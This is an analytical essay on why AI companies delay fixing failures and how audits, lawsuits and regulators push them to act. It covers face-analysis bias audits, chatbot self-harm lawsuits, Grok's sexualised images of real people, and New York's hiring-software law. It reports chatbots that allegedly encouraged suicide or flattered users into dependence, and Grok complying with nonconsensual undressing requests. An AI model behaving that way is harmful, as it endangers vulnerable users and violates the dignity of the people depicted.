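The share $\lambda$ is rarely zero, because a failure can harm the company in several ways. One is damage to its reputation, which 38% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 mention as a risk of AI. According to the National Law Review, this is the AI risk they mention most often. But a failure damages a company's reputation only if people find out about it, so the company has a reason to keep quiet about embarrassing failures as well as to prevent them.

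Customers punish a failure most reliably when they suffer from it themselves. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days of users' complaints. When the victims are other people, customers push less for a fix and may even oppose one. The British police forces that bought face-search software complained about the fix because it gave them fewer suspects, while the people at greater risk of a false match had no say in the purchase.

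Courts can help such people. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. In the example, a court could decide that the company should have spent $2 million to prevent $10 million of harm, and order it to pay the full $10 million. If every victim sued and won, $\lambda$ would be 100% and the company would make the fix. If the victims who sued had suffered only a tenth of the losses, $\lambda$ would return to 10%. Someone wrongly turned down by a lender's software may never learn of the error, and so may never sue. Amodei therefore wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone is not enough.

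Insurers benefit from preventing failures they would have to pay for. They can charge less to a company that installs a safeguard, or refuse to cover one that doesn't. But an insurer pays only what the company would otherwise have owed. If the company is liable for $1 million of the $10 million, the fix saves the insurer at most $1 million in claims, so the insurer has no reason to offer a discount large enough to cover a $2 million fix. Insurance can even weaken the company's incentive to prevent failures if the premium stays the same whatever the company does.

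An insurer could be more useful as a source of information, because it sees claims from many companies and may recognise a danger that a single company has not seen before. To find out whether this works for AI, researchers would need to compare premiums and claims before and after companies installed a particular safeguard.

### Calculation or ignorance

The cost model assumes that a company knows how much harm a failure does. Suppose the company bears the full $10 million cost but believes the figure is $1 million. It will skip the $2 million fix by mistake. Accurate information would be enough to change its decision, without a fine.

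Consistent with this explanation, Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the relevant risk beforehand in 58% of incidents when they had provided the system, but in only 24% when they had merely deployed it. Deployers can lose as much from a failure as providers can, so they may disclose less because they know less about how the systems fail. Or they may have covered the risk with a general warning about faulty products, which the study would not count because such a warning does not mention AI.

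A company that bears little of the harm from a flaw may have no financial reason to find out how serious the flaw is. Suppose a company thinks a flaw is equally likely to do $10 million of harm or none, a test would settle the question, and a fix costs $2 million. If the company bears all the harm, it should make the fix even without the test, because the expected harm is $5 million. The test is still worth up to $1 million, because it has a 50% chance of showing that the fix is unnecessary. If the company bears only 10% of the harm, it would lose at most $1 million, so it would not make the fix whatever the test showed, and the test is worth nothing to it. Even a free test by someone else would probably not lead to a fix, unless publishing the result also brought complaints, lawsuits or lost sales.

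## What audits, lawsuits and regulators have changed

Outsiders can press a company to fix a failure by publishing test results, suing or enforcing a law. If the company then fixes it within months, technical difficulty probably wasn't the main reason for the earlier delay. However, the company may have acted for some other reason, and the fix may not work.

### The companies that Gender Shades named

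The best-measured case began with *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial face-analysis software by the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. In May 2017 they gave photographs of members of parliament to products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Megvii, which labelled each face male or female. Women made up 44.6% of the people pictured, compared with less than a quarter in some widely used collections, and 46.4% of the people pictured had darker skin. The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018.

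In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named. The table shows how many percentage points higher each product's error rate was for darker-skinned women, always the group it classified worst, than for the group it classified best.

| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
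| Megvii | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

IBM released a new version within 66 days of receiving the results, and the other two named companies took about 190 days. Errors on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points, and no group did noticeably worse. So the companies could have built better products earlier. It is harder to say why they hadn't, because the audit revealed the fault and threatened to embarrass them at the same time. Either ignorance or a lack of incentive would fit the improvement.

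The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks, because nobody had tested those two companies in 2017. They may have improved just as much from a worse starting point. The sample of five companies is also very small, and Kairos had responded publicly to the original audit, so the audit had affected it too. A proper experiment would test every company first and then publicly name some of them, chosen at random.

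A company's own figures can also overstate an improvement. IBM reported a 3.46% error rate for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%.

Amazon's later results strengthen the case that audits matter. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports October 2019 tests of products on photographs of 80 celebrities. Amazon had by then been through a public audit too, and its gap in labelling gender was down to 0.5 points. Microsoft's was 0.25. Clarifai, which no public audit had covered, had a gap of 19.1 points. The photographs differed from those in the earlier tests, so the drop in Amazon's gap is only approximate.

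When the same products estimated age, Microsoft's and Amazon's both had gaps of about 29 points. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks that auditors test. That is plausible, but age is also harder to judge than gender, and Clarifai, which had not been audited, had a gap of only 11.2 points on age.

Labelling gender is a different task from identifying a suspect. A US government study of 189 algorithms found that when software checked whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to police. The mass protests over racism in policing at the time probably influenced the three companies more than an audit from two years earlier.

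### A police audit that stayed private

By contrast, outsiders did not learn the results of the British tests of police face searches for more than a year. Police returned to the biased setting only a month after tightening it, according to Wilding and Boffey, and the public found out in December 2025.

By then the government had already bought a better replacement, so publicity cannot have been the reason for the purchase. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the new algorithm reports that it can search accurately at settings with no significant difference between demographic groups. Publicity may have prompted closer scrutiny, since the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the old algorithm announced that police inspectors would examine how forces used it. The Home Office also argued that trained staff protected the public from the bias by checking every match.

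Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that in November 2026 inspectors still found a higher risk of false matches for ethnic minorities when police used retrospective facial recognition. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some did too little checking before they acted on one. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a false match.

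Police forces sometimes act earlier. Essex Police identified possible accuracy and bias problems in its live face recognition and paused it before the data protection regulator's audit, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). In November 2026 the government announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

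### Chatbots and self-harm

Chatbot companies had warnings about self-harm long before the main lawsuits. OpenAI got its warning around 2020, when one of its researchers tested the model behind Replika. In 2023 a Belgian man died by suicide after talking for weeks with a chatbot on another app, Chai. Chai's developers added a message that pointed users to help, but reporters who tested the updated app still got harmful answers.

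In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October, claiming that a dangerous product had caused his death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August, claiming that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has denied that its products were responsible.

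Several changes followed:

| Company | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Pop-up messages pointing users to a crisis line | October 2024, as Garcia sued |
| Character.AI | A separate model for users under 18 | December 2024, days after families in Texas sued |
| OpenAI | Parental controls | September 2025, a month after the Raines sued |
| OpenAI | An update to how ChatGPT answers people in distress | October 2025 |
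| Character.AI | No more open-ended chats for users under 18 | November 2025 |

Most of these steps needed little new technology, so the companies could probably have taken them sooner. They reduce harm in different ways. Character.AI's age limit cuts exposure, $N$, but doesn't make the chatbot safer for an adult in the same state of mind. Parental controls may help someone notice the danger in time. Only OpenAI's October update clearly lowered the failure rate, $p$, according to the company's own measurements. When the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a technical problem that a pop-up message does not solve.

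Chatbot companies faced pressure from regulators and lawmakers as well as from lawsuits. The US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven of them in September 2025, and California passed a law on companion chatbots the next month. The dates alone are not enough to separate the effects of the courts, the regulators and bad publicity.

It is also unclear how well the age limit works. Character.AI announced it on 29 October 2025 and limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day until it took effect, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes doubts about how the company would verify ages. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges in a complaint that the limit was not a complete ban, because teenagers could still use other features, such as one for setting up stories. Character.AI's own announcement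 is consistent with this allegation, since it promised teenagers videos and stories in place of chats.

In May 2025 a judge let most of Garcia's claims over Setzer's death go ahead, but at that stage the court had to assume that the facts she alleged were true. Kang's (2026) *Google, Character.AI To Settle Suicide, Violent Content Suits* reports that the two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and others, including one over a second teenager's suicide. As a result, no jury decided whether Character.AI's chatbot caused Setzer's death. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* counts five settled suits and describes the terms as confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the settlements cost the two companies, and other developers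 learn little about what a similar failure would cost them.

Independent tests suggest partial progress. In November 2025 the advocacy group Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory reported that leading chatbots had improved at responding to direct statements about suicide, but still missed warning signs that built up over a long conversation.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. Florida had sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They also allege that it used flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent, and released models without enough safety testing. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents some of the private plaintiffs, blames ChatGPT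 for the death of a 15-year-old. Courts have not yet decided these claims.

A growing number of lawsuits does not prove that the product changes failed, because some of the new cases may concern older versions of a chatbot. Garcia, for example, sued eight months after her son's death.

Making companies liable can also go too far. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) includes the objection that *strict liability*, which makes a company pay even if it took reasonable care, could discourage useful systems whose benefits a court never sees. Someone whom a chatbot talked out of suicide, for example, has no reason to sue. The objection is stronger against strict liability than against liability for carelessness.

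### Grok's images of real people

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is available on the social network X. By May 2025 users were asking it to undress women in photographs, and it often produced images of them in underwear or bikinis. In August a reporter at The Verge found that its new video tool produced topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift, although the reporter had not asked for nudity. So xAI had public warning of this failure months before it became a scandal.

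In late December 2025 X made it much easier to alter pictures on the site with Grok. Users flooded it with requests to sexualise photographs of women and, in some cases, children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in 11 days. It estimated that about three million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children. It did not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones.

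Regulators moved unusually fast. On 9 January 2026 X began allowing only paying users to generate images with Grok in replies. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days, and on 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The European Commission also opened an investigation on 26 January.

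Grok's public account stopped posting so many sexualised images, but the chatbot could still produce them in private. Nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person pictured had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The drop from 82% to 67% could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused the same or nearly the same requests.

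The rivals' refusals are strong evidence that xAI could have done much better. No filter will stop every user who keeps rewording a request, but that limit does not explain a chatbot that complies two-thirds of the time. X first responded by charging for the feature, which reduced the number of people who could do harm with it but left the failure in place for anyone who paid.

### New York City's law on hiring software

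New York City tried to use publicity systematically. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the group that the tool selects}}{\text{share of the most-selected group that it selects}}$$

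If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum and does not require an employer with a low ratio to change anything. It relies on applicants, journalists and lawyers to react to the published figures.

Few employers published audits. Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the institute Data & Society had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Some of the 373 employers for which they found no audit may not have used such software. The law also covers only tools that play a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law. An employer with an embarrassing result may also decide that its tool isn't covered, so published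 audits may look better than unpublished ones.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how the city enforced the law. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, the helpline sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

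Fines under the law run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 100 days could owe as much as $149,000, which is probably more than an audit costs. But if the chance of a fine is one in a thousand, the expected cost is $149, and a company that follows only its financial interest would skip the audit. The law's poor results are therefore weak evidence that a well-enforced version would fail.

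Even an employer that complies may rely on an outdated result. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini repeated the test three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in all. Of the four models audited in September 2025, two had been retired a year later, and a third was no longer available through the service used for the audit. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

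Every model favoured elite graduates in every round, so replacing a model did not remove the bias. But New York accepts an audit for up to a year, and an employer holding a year-old audit would not know how large the bias now was. The study recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, which only works if providers announce the changes. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice, and in both cases that Facchini could check, they gave less than they had promised.

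### The EU AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act will require more than publication. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, test for accuracy, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. The main duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them:

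- 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The original date was 2 August 2027.

The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The same agreement added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, a response to cases like Grok's.

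For now, the high-risk rules can influence companies only by prompting them to prepare. Once the rules apply, providers will report serious incidents to the authorities and not to the public, as Allmendinger and colleagues note, so the reports will not embarrass a company as Gender Shades did. Their effect will depend on whether the authorities investigate and fine providers. The delay gives researchers time to measure how often these products fail before the rules begin. Nobody had made such measurements for Amazon and Kairos before Gender Shades.

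### How far the famous cases can be trusted

Gender Shades is known partly because it worked and somebody measured the result. In a hypothetical set of 100 audits that find faults, 20 lead to repairs. If researchers follow up 15 of those 20 but only five of the other 80, then 75% of the published follow-ups will report success, although the true rate is 20%. Published cases can also understate success, because journalists like stories about failed repairs, and companies that quietly fix a fault after reading about a rival's may never appear in a study.

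The cases were also unusually easy for outsiders to examine. Anyone could send photographs to Microsoft's software or requests to Grok and see the results, whereas a rejected job applicant sees only the rejection. Pressure may therefore work best on failures that are easy to test, and counting successful audits would overstate what audits could do about hiring or credit.

This selection matters much less for judging how technically difficult a repair is. One repair confirmed by outsiders is enough to show that a repair was possible, however unusual the case. Microsoft's 2018 improvement meets that standard for labelling gender in photographs of politicians. An announcement is not enough, since Grok was still complying with most of the reporters' requests two weeks after X announced its restriction on 14 January.
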